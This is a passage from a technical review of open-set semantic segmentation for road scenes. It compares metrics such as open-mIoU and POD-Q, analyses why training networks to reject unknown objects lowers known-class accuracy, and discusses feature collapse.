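The smallest count equals the area of a square about 44 pixels on a side, and the largest a square about 141 pixels on a side. All four versions have the same closed-set accuracy. Liu and colleagues evidently thought the differences in count mattered, since they cite the lower count as a benefit of the contrastive loss.

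Even the worst of these versions rejects only about 1% of an ordinary German street, far less than the figures on harder datasets would suggest. But these images have no labels for unknown objects, so the counts don't show how many the same threshold would catch, and a detector can always reduce its false alarms by catching fewer of them.

The two sides disagree less in practice than the word "orthogonal" implies. Liu and colleagues report open-mIoU themselves, and RPL does very well on it. A paper can report closed-set accuracy to show how retraining changed the predicted labels, and open-mIoU to show how much accuracy remains after rejection.

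### ISSU and the choice of threshold

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a simulator, which is a real weakness. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a set of photographs of Indian roads labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes plus one label for unknown objects such as loose tyres, water tanks, animals and deep potholes.

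ISSU has 3,436 training images and two test sets. The first contains 980 images collected in the same way as the training images, and the second contains 1,140 labelled, lower-quality frames from a consumer dashcam. The annotators labelled an object as unknown only if it stood on the road or within two metres of it. They marked auto-rickshaws as void because they are so common on these roads, even though no Cityscapes class covers them. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how systems handle them.

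Laskar and colleagues compute open-mIoU at two thresholds. The first is set so that a method detects 95% of unknown pixels, as in Grcić and Šegvić's procedure, and the second so that it wrongly rejects 5% of known pixels. The table shows methods trained on ISSU. PixOOD uses DINOv2 features to find unusual pixels, and PEBAL runs on Mask2Former instead of its original network.

| Method | Test images | FPR95 | Unknown pixels caught at 5% false rejection | Closed-set mIoU | Open-mIoU at 95% caught | Open-mIoU at 5% false rejection |
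|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | Standard | 39.4% | 50.9% | 65.8 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| RbA, no outliers | Standard | 73.4% | 93.6% | 73.1 | 36.4 | 66.4 |
| EAM, no outliers | Standard | 5.9% | 94.4% | 73.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| RbA, with outliers | Standard | 3.9% | 95.9% | 72.9 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
| EAM, with outliers | Dashcam | 91.4% | 84.4% | 59.5 | 6.7 | 55.7 |
| PEBAL, with outliers | Dashcam | 24.7% | 77.1% | 57.8 | 46.2 | 55.7 |

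The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. PixOOD beats RbA without outlier training by 11.4 points at one threshold and loses to it by 5.5 at the other.

RbA's result also shows how sensitive the 95% rule can be to small differences between detectors. At 5% false rejection, RbA already catches 93.6% of unknown pixels, but to reach 95% it has to reject 73.4% of known pixels, and its open-mIoU falls by 30 points. EAM catches 94.4% at 5% false rejection and needs only a slightly lower threshold to reach 95%, so it keeps an open-mIoU of 66.5, 30 points higher than RbA's.

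Bad light seems to cause many of the false rejections. RbA without outlier training has an FPR95 of 5.59% on daylight images, but 97.44% on the 132 of 980 standard test images taken at night, at dawn, or in rain or fog. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* shows examples in which RbA rejects most of the image and still misses all or part of the unknown object.

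The supplement also gives results for eleven methods trained on Cityscapes and tested on the standard ISSU images, a setup closer to driving in an unfamiliar country. These results limit Grcić and Šegvić's argument. At the 95% threshold, nine of the eleven methods lost between 23 and 61 points from their closed-set accuracy. At 5% false rejection, the same nine lost less than four points, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order as they did on closed-set accuracy. UNO, for example, had a closed-set mIoU of 68.11 and an open score of 12.03 at the 95% threshold and 65.58 at 5% false rejection.

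Closed-set accuracy doesn't reflect most of the accuracy lost on known classes if a developer insists on catching 95% of unknown pixels. At a more lenient threshold, it can be a fairly good guide to the accuracy that remains, but more unknown pixels go undetected. At 5% false rejection, those nine methods missed between 20% and 67% of them.

### When unknown pixels are rare

Open-mIoU barely reflects those misses, which is a serious problem with the measure. If unknown objects cover another 200 pixels in the earlier example of 1,000 road pixels, a network without rejection labels them all as road, and its open-IoU is 900/1,250, or 0.72. With rejection on, the detector catches 95% of the unknown pixels, misses 10 and wrongly rejects 90 road pixels. The open-IoU rises to the 0.764 calculated earlier, so rejection is worth having.

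Now suppose the crate is farther away and covers only 20 pixels. With rejection off, the open-IoU is 900/1,070, or 0.841. With rejection on, the detector misses one unknown pixel and still rejects 90 road pixels, so the open-IoU falls to 810/1,051, or 0.771. The same detector now lowers the score, even though the crate is no less dangerous.

Real test sets resemble the second case more than the first. Unknown objects cover 1.0% of the pixels in StreetHazards, 2.18% in the standard ISSU test and 1.2% in its dashcam frames. Known classes cover 89.6% of the pixels in the standard ISSU test, so rejecting 5% of them affects about 4.5% of all pixels. Missing every unknown object would affect less than half as many pixels.

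Laskar and colleagues warn that a system can avoid any drop from closed-set to open-set accuracy by detecting nothing. This isn't quite true under the formula, because missed objects still count as false positives for whatever classes the network assigns them, but the drop can be very small. Mask2Anomaly, trained on Cityscapes and run on the dashcam frames at 5% false rejection, caught only a third of the unknown pixels, yet its open-mIoU was 33.33 against a closed-set accuracy of 33.99. The network made so many errors on these frames that many of the rejected pixels were probably already mislabeled, which would help keep the drop small.

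The formula also gives a missed crate pixel about the same weight as a wrongly rejected road pixel. In the worked example, each false rejection lowers the IoU by 0.00095 on average, and each missed crate pixel lowers it by 0.00081. Few people would accept that weighting for a fast-moving car. A high open-mIoU is good evidence that rejection preserved accuracy on the known classes, but it provides very little evidence about whether the car will detect an obstacle.

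### Giving unknown objects equal weight

Mohan, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, chose a measure in which unknown objects count as much as all the known classes together. Their task is panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, so that two neighbouring cars become two regions. They compute panoptic quality, PQ, for each class:

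PQ = (sum of IoU over matched regions) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

Here the counts are of regions instead of pixels, and a predicted region matches a true one if their IoU exceeds 0.5. PQ_in is the average over known classes, and PQ_out is the quality for unknown objects. The final score is the geometric mean:

POD-Q = √(PQ_in × PQ_out)

A system that never rejects anything has a PQ_out of zero and therefore a POD-Q of zero, however well it labels known classes. The number of unknown pixels in the test doesn't affect this. On Cityscapes scenes with pasted objects, thresholding the softmax gave a PQ_in of 47.6 and a PQ_out of 3.4. Their arithmetic mean is 25.5, but the published POD-Q is 12.8. Mohan and colleagues' own network, PoDS, scored 62.2 and 45.9, for a POD-Q of 53.4.

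Panoptic segmentation results also support measuring performance on known classes when unknown objects are present. A panoptic version of entropy training lowered quality from 63.9 to 60.7 on ordinary Cityscapes images, and its quality on known classes was 55.6 on scenes with pasted objects. The ordinary images therefore showed less than half of the 8.3-point difference, though the pasted objects also cover parts of the scene and may make the known classes harder to segment. PoDS, which keeps its original panoptic network frozen and adds new decoders beside it, went from 63.7 to 63.1 on ordinary images and to 62.2 on scenes with pasted objects.

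The geometric mean has its own weakness, because a gain on unknown objects can cancel a loss on known classes. If PoDS's quality on known classes fell from 62.2 to 50, a rise from 45.9 to 57.1 on unknown objects would leave POD-Q unchanged. No supporter of retraining has proposed accepting a loss nearly that large. Mohan and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting both parts alongside POD-Q.

More recent work has also moved towards separate figures. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for 3D driving data, reports that neither closed-set accuracy nor the ranking of anomaly scores reliably predicts open-set performance. One model's open-mIoU was 18.01 points below its closed-set mIoU on the same test scenes. Combining laser scans with camera images improved closed-set accuracy in familiar surroundings but gave no consistent advantage when unknown objects were present. The benchmark applies a threshold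 fixed on validation data, as a car would have to. It lists the IoU for unknown objects separately from open-mIoU, so good labels for road and sky can't offset an overlooked crate in that score.

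## Why retraining harms known classes and which parts of the network to change

Training a network to reject unknown objects has lowered its closed-set accuracy by between 0.05 and 7 points of mIoU. This wide range suggests that much of the loss comes from how researchers retrain the network and is avoidable. Researchers have proposed several causes for the loss, but the evidence for them is uneven.

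### How training on a sofa can relabel a car

A pixel's label changes only when another class's logit rises above the one that was largest. In the toy network, one entropy-training step of size 1 on the sofa pixel lowers the car logit by 0.51 and raises the road logit by 0.22.

Suppose a pixel on a real car in deep shade has logits of 3 for car and 2.6 for road. If the network computes similar features for the two pixels, the step may change both in the same way, leaving the real car with 2.49 for car and 2.82 for road, so it is labelled road. DenseHybrid's likelihood loss lowers both logits, by 0.84 for car and 0.11 for road, but this changes the gap by the same 0.73 and produces the same wrong label. The ordinary loss on known pixels has the opposite effect, and the final label depends on which effect is stronger.

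Nayal and colleagues show cases where their network mistook tractors and boats for known vehicles and distant animals for pedestrians. If a network can barely tell a distant sheep from a pedestrian, training it to lower the "person" score on sheep pasted into training images will probably lower that score on some pedestrians too.

However, a model can become less confident about known pixels without changing their labels. When Chan and colleagues used void regions as outliers, the entropy of ordinary pixels rose but the segmentation hardly changed. Lower confidence therefore explains little of the loss in closed-set accuracy.

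A related explanation is that the two training goals pull shared weights in opposite directions. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gradient Aligned Context Optimization* (Tong, Song and Lai, 2024) found this conflict in whole-image classification and reduced it with gradient projection. In its usual form, this technique removes the part of one goal's training step that would undo the other's. Suppose training on the known classes would change a network's first weight by +1, while training on outliers would change that weight by −0.6 and a second one by +0.8. Projection drops the −0.6 and keeps the +0.8. If the steps are small enough, training on the outliers then no longer harms the known classes.

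That result is only indirect evidence about scene parsing, since Tong and colleagues adjusted the text prompts of an image classifier. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) is more relevant because it deals with segmentation. Its method trains the function that turns the network's outputs into an anomaly score before fine-tuning the network, which worked better than doing both at once. According to the paper, this is because an uncalibrated score can disrupt the features if training relies on it from the start. The paper describes only damage to rejection, so it is unclear whether the same disruption would change the labels of known pixels.

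Liu and colleagues propose that retraining shifts the boundaries between known classes, so that pixels from rare classes, such as fence or sidewalk, are classified as common ones, such as road. This is plausible, but their evidence is a sketch and an average, which doesn't show which classes lost accuracy. PEBAL lost 1.27 points of mIoU on the Cityscapes test images, or about 24 points of IoU summed over 19 classes. One rare class could have lost all 24, or every class could have lost 1.27 points.

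The explanation with the least support is that rejection uses up some of the network's capacity, which Grcić and Šegvić mention but do not test. If capacity were the main problem, letting the whole network adapt should help, because the new task could use more weights. In the one experiment that tried this on ordinary street photographs, adapting the whole network made things worse.

### Training different parts of Mask2Former

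Nayal and colleagues ran that experiment on a Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes. They trained different parts of the network with the RbA outlier loss and kept the rest frozen. The run on the transformer decoder also trained the small final layers that turn refined queries into masks and classes.

| Part trained | Share of weights | mIoU | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound, AP / FPR95 |
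|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.25 | 78.45 / 11.83% | 60.96 / 10.63% |
| Final layers | 0.21% | 82.20 | 85.42 / 6.92% | 70.81 / 6.30% |
| Pixel decoder | 4.66% | 81.59 | 75.83 / 10.51% | 69.80 / 6.77% |
| Transformer decoder | 1.93% | 80.24 | 85.08 / 10.18% | 72.60 / 5.51% |
| Whole network | 100% | 80.81 | 76.00 / 9.50% | 73.88 / 6.02% |

This is the best direct evidence that the choice of weights to retrain matters. With the same starting network and the same loss, the drop in mIoU ranged from 0.05 to 2.01 points. Retraining only the transformer decoder lowered mIoU more than retraining the whole network, so the drop did not simply grow with the number of trained weights. This may be because the decoder refines queries that specialise in particular classes. Retraining it alone could disrupt those queries, while retraining the whole network could let the other parts adjust to the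 change.

The extra loss of accuracy brought very little improvement in detecting unknown objects. Training the whole network gave the best AP on LostAndFound, about three points higher than training the final layers, but on RoadAnomaly its AP was lower than with no outlier training.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger parts of the network. Nayal and colleagues describe only one fine-tuning recipe, with 2,000 steps and an initial learning rate of 0.0001, the same rate they first used to train the network. That rate may suit a few small layers but be too high for a whole network that has already been trained. Chan and colleagues used a tenth of that rate when they retrained all of DeepLabv3+. Nayal and colleagues also report no run that continued training the whole network without outliers, so some of the 1.44 points it lost may come from restarting the training.

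### When training more of the network helped

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result on panoramic images in *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*. They built a mask-based network on a frozen CLIP image encoder and fine-tuned the network with the RbA loss and a second loss that uses text prompts. They trained the final layers in every run, then measured mIoU on 360-degree street images without unknown objects.

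| Part trained | Weights trained | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Final layers only | 0.40 million | 56.21 |
| With transformer decoder | 2.82 million | 60.99 |
| With pixel decoder | 7.07 million | 66.07 |
| With both decoders | 9.49 million | 64.81 |

Training only the final layers, which was safest for Nayal and colleagues, gave the worst result here, almost ten points below the best run. But this fine-tuning lasted 30,000 steps instead of 2,000 and added the 25,000 images of Mapillary Vistas, which come from many places and cameras. The network had learned from ordinary Cityscapes photographs, while the test images were stretched panoramas. A network with more trainable weights could learn more from the new photographs, and that gain probably outweighed any harm from the outliers. The results for training length fit this explanation. On panoramas with unknown objects added, mIoU rose from 57.49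 after 15,000 steps to 63.30 after 30,000, even though the network had also seen twice as many pasted outliers by then.

For ordinary photographs, Duan and colleagues went back to training only the final layers. In both experiments, training the pixel decoder preserved more accuracy than training the transformer decoder. A developer with new labelled street images might therefore unfreeze the pixel decoder, while one who only wants to add rejection has good reason to keep it frozen.

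Adapters are another way to limit the damage. Rai and colleagues use a dual-stream adapter, with one stream for known classes and another for anomalies. It addresses the conflict between the two goals by treating a pasted patch as background in the first stream and as an anomaly in the second. Outlier training lowered the network's mIoU by only 0.31 points, but the separate streams may not be the reason the loss was small. Rai and colleagues also tested an ordinary single-stream adapter, which scored 83.30 mIoU before outlier training, but they don't report its mIoU afterwards, so the two designs' losses can't be compared.

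### Pasting fewer objects

Even retraining only the final layers can harm accuracy on known classes if the network sees too many outliers. Nayal and colleagues varied the probability of pasting an object into each training image and averaged the results over five runs. At 16 images per step, 2,000 steps use 32,000 images.

| Probability of pasting | Images with an outlier | mIoU | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 |
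|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,600 | 82.28 | 84.34 / 9.12% |
| 0.1 | about 3,200 | 82.15 | 85.48 / 7.24% |
| 0.2 | about 6,400 | 81.54 | 85.74 / 7.90% |
| 0.4 | about 12,800 | 81.27 | 84.97 / 9.19% |

The mIoU varied by less than 0.1 between runs, so the drop of about one point from the first row to the last is too large to be noise. At 0.05 the network lost no mIoU, and its AP was still almost six points higher than before outlier training. This is strong evidence that, at least for this network, training for rejection does not have to lower mIoU. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 was a poor trade-off because it raised AP by only about a quarter of a point, while lowering mIoU by 0.6 points and slightly increasing false alarms.

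It's harder to say why more pasting hurts. The RbA loss on an outlier pixel is

max(0, 5 − RbA)²

The RbA score cannot exceed zero, so the loss never falls below 25 and keeps pushing the class scores down however low they already are. Doubling the number of pasted objects therefore roughly doubles the total push against the known classes. A few pasted objects with a more heavily weighted loss might cause the same damage. An experiment that varied the number of objects and the loss weight separately could test this.

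Duan and colleagues found no such steady decline on their panoramas. Their mIoU rose from 62.47 at a probability of 0.1 to 63.30 at 0.3, then dropped to 62.17 at 0.4. These differences are small, and the extra training images also make them harder to interpret. AP fell from 86.30 to 80.97 as the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5, so heavy exposure didn't help rejection either.

### Three losses on the same layers

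Nayal and colleagues tested whether training few weights is enough to protect the known classes, almost regardless of the loss. They fine-tuned the final layers of the same Mask2Former with three different losses. Each run started from the same weights and used the same method of pasting outliers.

| Loss | mIoU | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (largest logit as score) | 82.25 | 77.31 / 16.90% | 58.52 / 22.14% |
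| RbA | 82.20 | 85.42 / 6.92% | 70.81 / 6.30% |
| DenseHybrid | 80.27 | 78.57 / 12.28% | 36.94 / 21.12% |
| PEBAL | 75.32 | 79.01 / 7.21% | 62.67 / 25.60% |

PEBAL lost 6.93 points of mean IoU and DenseHybrid lost 1.98, although both trained the same small layers as RbA (DenseHybrid also needs an extra output for outliers). Over 19 classes, PEBAL's drop adds up to about 132 points of IoU. A single class can lose at most 100, so at least two classes must have got worse.

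A small layer can do this much harm because it computes the class probabilities that determine every label. Suppose a query outlines a bus and gives it a probability of 0.50 for "bus" and 0.45 for "truck". If fine-tuning moves those to 0.46 and 0.49, and no other query covers the region, every pixel of the bus gets the label "truck". Freezing the 99.79% of the network outside this layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels stay the same.

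The harm from training with PEBAL's loss also depends on the architecture and on which weights are trained. The same approach lowered mIoU by 1.27 points on DeepLabv3+, where it trained only the final block, compared with 6.93 points on the other network. When Liu and colleagues used PEBAL's loss to train a side block on a frozen DeepLabv3+, the predicted labels could not change, so mIoU did not fall.

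### Was the test fair to PEBAL?

The outlier objectives probably don't explain the whole drop in known-class accuracy. Nayal and colleagues trained with PEBAL for 5,000 steps and with RbA for 2,000. Their RbA run also kept Mask2Former's ordinary losses, which teach the network to outline and classify regions, but the objectives they give for PEBAL and DenseHybrid don't include those losses. If those runs really left them out, part of the drop comes from their absence.

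A more basic problem is the scale of the scores. PEBAL was designed for logits, which can take any value, and its original energy limits were −12 for known pixels and −6 for outliers. Mask2Former's class scores are never negative and are often close to 0 or 1. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so it can't exceed −log 19 = −2.94, its value when all 19 scores are zero. Nayal and colleagues chose new limits by experiment, −3.5 for known pixels and −2.5 for outliers. According to the published formula, no outlier can reach −2.5, so the loss never stops penalizing outlier pixels.

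Known pixels can also miss the energy limit. A perfectly classified road pixel, with a score of 1 for road and 0 for the other 18 classes, has an energy of −3.03, above the limit of −3.5. To meet the limit by raising only the road score, the network would have to raise it to about 2.7, which would take the full votes of nearly three queries. The loss can also lower the energy by raising the scores of the wrong classes. At this pixel, road gets only 13% of the total gradient, and the other 18 classes share 87%. In an ordinary network with a logit of 12 for road and at most 2 for any other class, road would get more than 99.9%.

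Road still gets more of the push than any other single class, so this alone doesn't reverse the label. But it rewards the network for assigning score to classes that aren't there, which is unlikely to help the segmentation.

The scale also nearly removes the pixel-to-pixel variation in the abstention penalty that made PEBAL distinctive. At the two original limits, the loss for rejecting a known pixel outright was 4.97 and 3.58. Here it would be 2.22 for the perfect road pixel and 2.16 for a pixel with no class scores. The loss is now lower and almost the same for every known pixel.

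The drop of 6.93 points is therefore weak evidence that PEBAL's loss is worse than the others. It's much better evidence that a developer shouldn't assume a loss will reduce accuracy by the same amount on a new architecture. DenseHybrid's smaller drop should be read with some of the same caution. Nayal and colleagues also tried four other losses with the RbA score on the same layers, including one that, like entropy training, pushes outliers towards equal class probabilities. These would have made a cleaner comparison, but the reported results cover only rejection, not mIoU.

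### Real and artificial outliers

The choice of outliers also affects accuracy on known classes. Grcić and Šegvić trained DenseHybrid once with real objects from ADE20K and once with patches from a normalizing flow, a generative model trained on the street images. Delić and colleagues made a similar comparison for UNO. The table gives closed-set mIoU.

| Method and network | Test images | Real outliers | Artificial outliers |
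|---|---|---|---|
| DenseHybrid, DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes validation | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| DenseHybrid, LDN-121 | StreetHazards | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| UNO, Mask2Former | Cityscapes validation | 83.7 | 83.5 |

Artificial outliers did worse each time, though the difference for UNO is too small to mean much. On StreetHazards, where the original network scored 65.0, they lowered the score by 3.7 points instead of 2.0. Rejection was also worse, with an AP of 19.7 instead of 30.2.

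The flow's training may explain this. It makes the patches resemble pieces of real street images, but also steers them towards patterns that are hard for the segmentation network to classify. The patches are therefore meant to lie just outside the known classes. A network that learns to reject them has to draw its boundary very close to ordinary road and pavement, and may reject some of those too. A real sofa usually lies farther from the known classes. This would fit the idea that known pixels are classified less accurately when they resemble the outliers, but the flow also trains alongside the segmentation network, which could have its own effect.

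In another experiment, Grcić and Šegvić compared several sources of outliers, including crops cut from the known street images. If outliers harm the known classes by resembling them, teaching a network to reject pieces of ordinary street should damage those classes badly. The experiment doesn't test this because it compared the sources only by AP, which measures how well the network detects outliers. The crops averaged 60.1 over four datasets, and whole ADE20K objects averaged 73.6. Shoeb and colleagues noted in 2025 that little research had examined how the choice of outliers affects rejection, and its effect on known classes has received even less attention in these comparisons.

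### An experiment that would separate the causes

Hölle and colleagues sort rejection methods by whether each method freezes the segmentation network and whether it trains on outliers. An experiment to explain the loss of accuracy would also have to vary the architecture and the loss function, changing one factor at a time.

An experiment could start with two networks on the same backbone, one that classifies pixels and one that classifies regions. In each, researchers would train the final layers, the decoder or the whole network. They would use the entropy, PEBAL, DenseHybrid and RbA losses, rescaled to suit each network's scores, and paste outliers into 5%, 10% or 40% of the images. Every run would keep the network's ordinary loss. Each choice of trained weights would also need a control run without outliers, to measure the effect of longer training alone.

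That makes 78 settings, or 390 runs with five repeats of each. At 2,000 steps per run, the total is 780,000 steps, less than nine times the 90,000 that Nayal and colleagues used to train one Mask2Former. Trying three learning rates for each setting would raise the total to about 26 times their 90,000. That is expensive, but a large laboratory could easily afford it.

The runs should record which pixels' predicted labels changed, as well as mIoU, because the proposed causes would produce different patterns of damage.

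| Proposed cause | What the runs should show if it matters |
|---|---|
| Known pixels resemble outliers | Changed labels cluster where the network's features are close to those of pasted objects |
| The two goals conflict | Accuracy falls most when the two training steps point in opposite directions, and gradient projection prevents much of the loss |
| Common classes absorb rare ones | Fence and sidewalk pixels become road more often than the reverse, relative to the control run |
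| Rejection uses up capacity | Repeating the runs with a larger backbone reduces the loss, even when the pasted objects stay the same |

The researchers would also have to compare settings that reject unknown objects equally well, since a loss can look harmless only because it barely changes the network and so does not improve rejection. Further runs could add distillation, which penalises the retrained network for departing from the original network's outputs on known pixels. RPL already trains its side block in a similar way, with the frozen network's labels as the target. If distillation preserved the labels without weakening rejection, a developer could safely retrain much more of the network.

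The experiment would also test the claim in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* that anomaly losses improve accuracy on known classes when the network learns both tasks together. The method's final version gives ordinary cross-entropy a weight of zero and trains segmentation with focal loss, which emphasizes hard pixels, and Dice loss, which rewards overlap between predicted and true regions. Either loss could raise mIoU without the anomaly losses. A run with the same two segmentation losses and no anomaly training would show how much of the improvement remains.

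## Whether better accuracy on known classes brings better rejection

The methods described so far add rejection while trying to protect accuracy on the known classes. A network that labels known classes better may also reject unknown objects better, in which case a developer could improve rejection just by training a better segmentation network. This idea comes from image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture.

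### The correlation in image classification

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on some of the classes in a dataset and tested whether it could reject pictures of the others. On CIFAR-10, for example, it learned six classes and had to reject the other four. Across several datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for rejecting unknown ones.

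Some of that figure probably comes from differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unfamiliar digits, while the varied photographs of TinyImageNet make both tasks hard. Pooling the two produces a strong correlation even if better training doesn't improve rejection. A larger experiment on ImageNet avoids this problem, because every network was tested on the same 1,000 known classes. The networks had to reject 1,000 other classes, either close in meaning to the known ones or far from them. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

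Vaze and colleagues also changed the training and found that rejection improved, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. In earlier work on TinyImageNet, the plain softmax score had an AUROC of 57.7. With longer training, more varied image augmentation and label smoothing (which discourages full confidence), its AUROC rose to 82.7, compared with 79.3 for the best specialised method until then.

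Their explanation relies on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In theory, cross-entropy training on unlimited data produces such a classifier, so more accurate networks should be better calibrated and have low confidence on unfamiliar pictures. The step from calibration to low confidence on unfamiliar pictures is weak, because calibration concerns pictures of known classes, for which some label is correct. A network could be perfectly calibrated on cars and roads and still label every sofa "car" with 99% confidence.

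### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of a single architecture, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They ran 21 anomaly scores on each version, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

The original ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.19%. Among versions up to that level, the more accurate ones rejected unknown objects better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, so higher accuracy no longer helped, but the value is too close to zero to call a trade-off. The improvement below that level may not be due to accuracy itself, because most of the less accurate versions had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered images and also brings its logits closer together.

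The near-perfect correlation among ResNets in the earlier study came from networks of different sizes, so it may reflect capacity as much as accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues held the size fixed and found that training recipes such as MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels, compress the network's features and narrow the spread of its largest logits, so known and unknown pictures overlap more. This most harmed anomaly scores that depend on the size of particular activations. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers, was much steadier. The pairing of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in results, far more than the network or the score alone.

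The study also suggests why accuracy and rejection so often rise together when researchers use the softmax score. That score is low on many known pictures that the network gets wrong, so it confuses them with unknown ones. Its AUROC was 90.72 when the known pictures were ones the network had labelled correctly, but only 67.70 when they were ones it had mislabelled. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by accuracy *a*:

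AUROC = a × 90.72 + (1 − a) × 67.70

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, AUROC rises from 83.8 to 86.1, even though the network has become no better at telling either correctly or incorrectly labelled known pictures from unknown ones. With GRAM, the AUROCs for these two groups were 89.67 and 89.66, so the same improvement in accuracy would add almost nothing. The larger share of correctly labelled pictures can't fully explain the rise and levelling-off, since both also appeared among correctly labelled pictures alone.

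Training directly for rejection also has problems at this scale. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure was the best method on the standard small benchmarks but struggled on large ones. It can also reduce accuracy on kinds of images that the usual test leaves out. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure and tested both versions on altered pictures of the known classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these by more than 10%. If segmentation networks behave the same way, one that loses a point on Cityscapes could lose more in fog or at night.

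### Better masks, worse class scores

In segmentation, accuracy on known classes can improve while rejection of unknown objects gets worse. Mask2Former normally refines its queries through nine decoder layers. When Nayal and colleagues varied the number of layers, they found that adding layers raised mIoU on Cityscapes but lowered AP and raised FPR95 on RoadAnomaly, so they used a single layer.

To find the cause, they measured each part of the loss on the Cityscapes validation images. With more layers, the two losses for mask outlines fell, but the loss for classifying the regions rose. They also repeated the test in which each class keeps only its specialist query, and the network's mIoU in this test fell as the decoder got deeper. They argue that extra layers improve the masks but weaken the class information in the queries, and that rejection depends more on class information than on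 precise outlines.

Classification can get worse while mIoU rises, because mIoU depends only on which class comes first, whereas the classification loss depends on the probability. Suppose a network outlines a bus more accurately, but its probability for "bus" in that region falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The label stays the same and the IoU rises, but the classification loss also rises, from 0.05 to 0.51. If one query covers the region completely, the largest class score also falls from 0.95 to 0.60, which makes the bus look more like an unknown object.

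The average loss could also rise because deeper decoders make a few very confident mistakes. A region that gets a probability of only 0.001 for its true class adds a loss of 6.9, as much as thirteen or fourteen of the low-confidence buses. These decoders might be just as confident about an unknown object such as a sofa. Histograms of the class probabilities on known and unknown regions would show which explanation is correct.

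More capacity isn't harmful in itself. In the same experiments, adding queries improved AP on both RoadAnomaly and the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound. Mask2Anomaly's extra attention term raised both mIoU and AP. The effect seems to depend on whether a change improves the outlines, the class scores or both, and mIoU doesn't distinguish between these.

### A score of 90% on twenty classes

Grcić and Šegvić found a more extreme case in everyday photographs, with 20 known classes from Pascal VOC. Closed-set mIoU was above 90%, but open-mIoU peaked at 41.0%.

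DenseHybrid achieved that best result. ODIN reached only 6.5% and the largest logit 13.2%, so the choice of method mattered greatly even with accurate closed-set models. Even DenseHybrid had an FPR95 of 43.0%. If it rejected the same share of correctly labelled pixels, those false rejections alone would cut an IoU of 0.90 to about 0.51. Any unknown objects that kept a known label would lower it further.

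Grcić and Šegvić attribute the difficulty of rejecting unknown objects to the resemblance between classes such as horse and zebra, the variety within classes (there are many kinds of potted plant) and the large number of unknown classes. The training set-up may also contribute. They replaced the background of every training image with a uniform average colour to keep unknown objects out of training. The network therefore only has to distinguish a horse from other known classes, such as bus, and can score above 90% without learning to recognise the stripes that distinguish a zebra.

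### Feature collapse

Researchers call this loss of information feature collapse. Cross-entropy training rewards a feature only if it helps to separate the classes on the list. Suppose a network has to distinguish only cars from road, and one feature records whether a surface is raised above the ground:

| Object | Raised | Upholstered outside |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Sofa | 1 | 1 |

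The first feature is enough for perfect accuracy. The second would show that the sofa is unknown, but it is 0 for both known classes, so learning it doesn't lower the loss. If the network drops the second feature, its features for cars and sofas become identical, which is the problem the golf cart posed for frozen networks.

Li and colleagues produced this effect with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector could reject dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The training task did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

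Li and colleagues then measured how much information survives in networks trained on all of ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on each network's features for both known and unknown pictures, which no real detector could do because it would need the unknown pictures in advance. Even this classifier made errors on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues regard those errors as irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear detector might do better, and so might one that uses features from an earlier layer, as residual pattern learning (RPL) does in street scenes.

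A second difficulty is determining which of the surviving features matter. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the features most useful against a particular set of unknown pictures, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but features chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Small modules trained on pasted objects may help frozen networks so much because the pasted objects indicate which features to use. The result also suggests that such training may not help with unknowns that differ from the training examples. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknowns. The network then rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

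Feature collapse doesn't mean that better accuracy must worsen rejection. A network that labels known classes badly has probably missed features that would help with both tasks. Once it has learned enough features to separate the known classes, though, training it for higher accuracy does little to make it learn more. That would fit the ResNet-50 experiments, where rejection improved at first and then levelled off.

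### Three backbones

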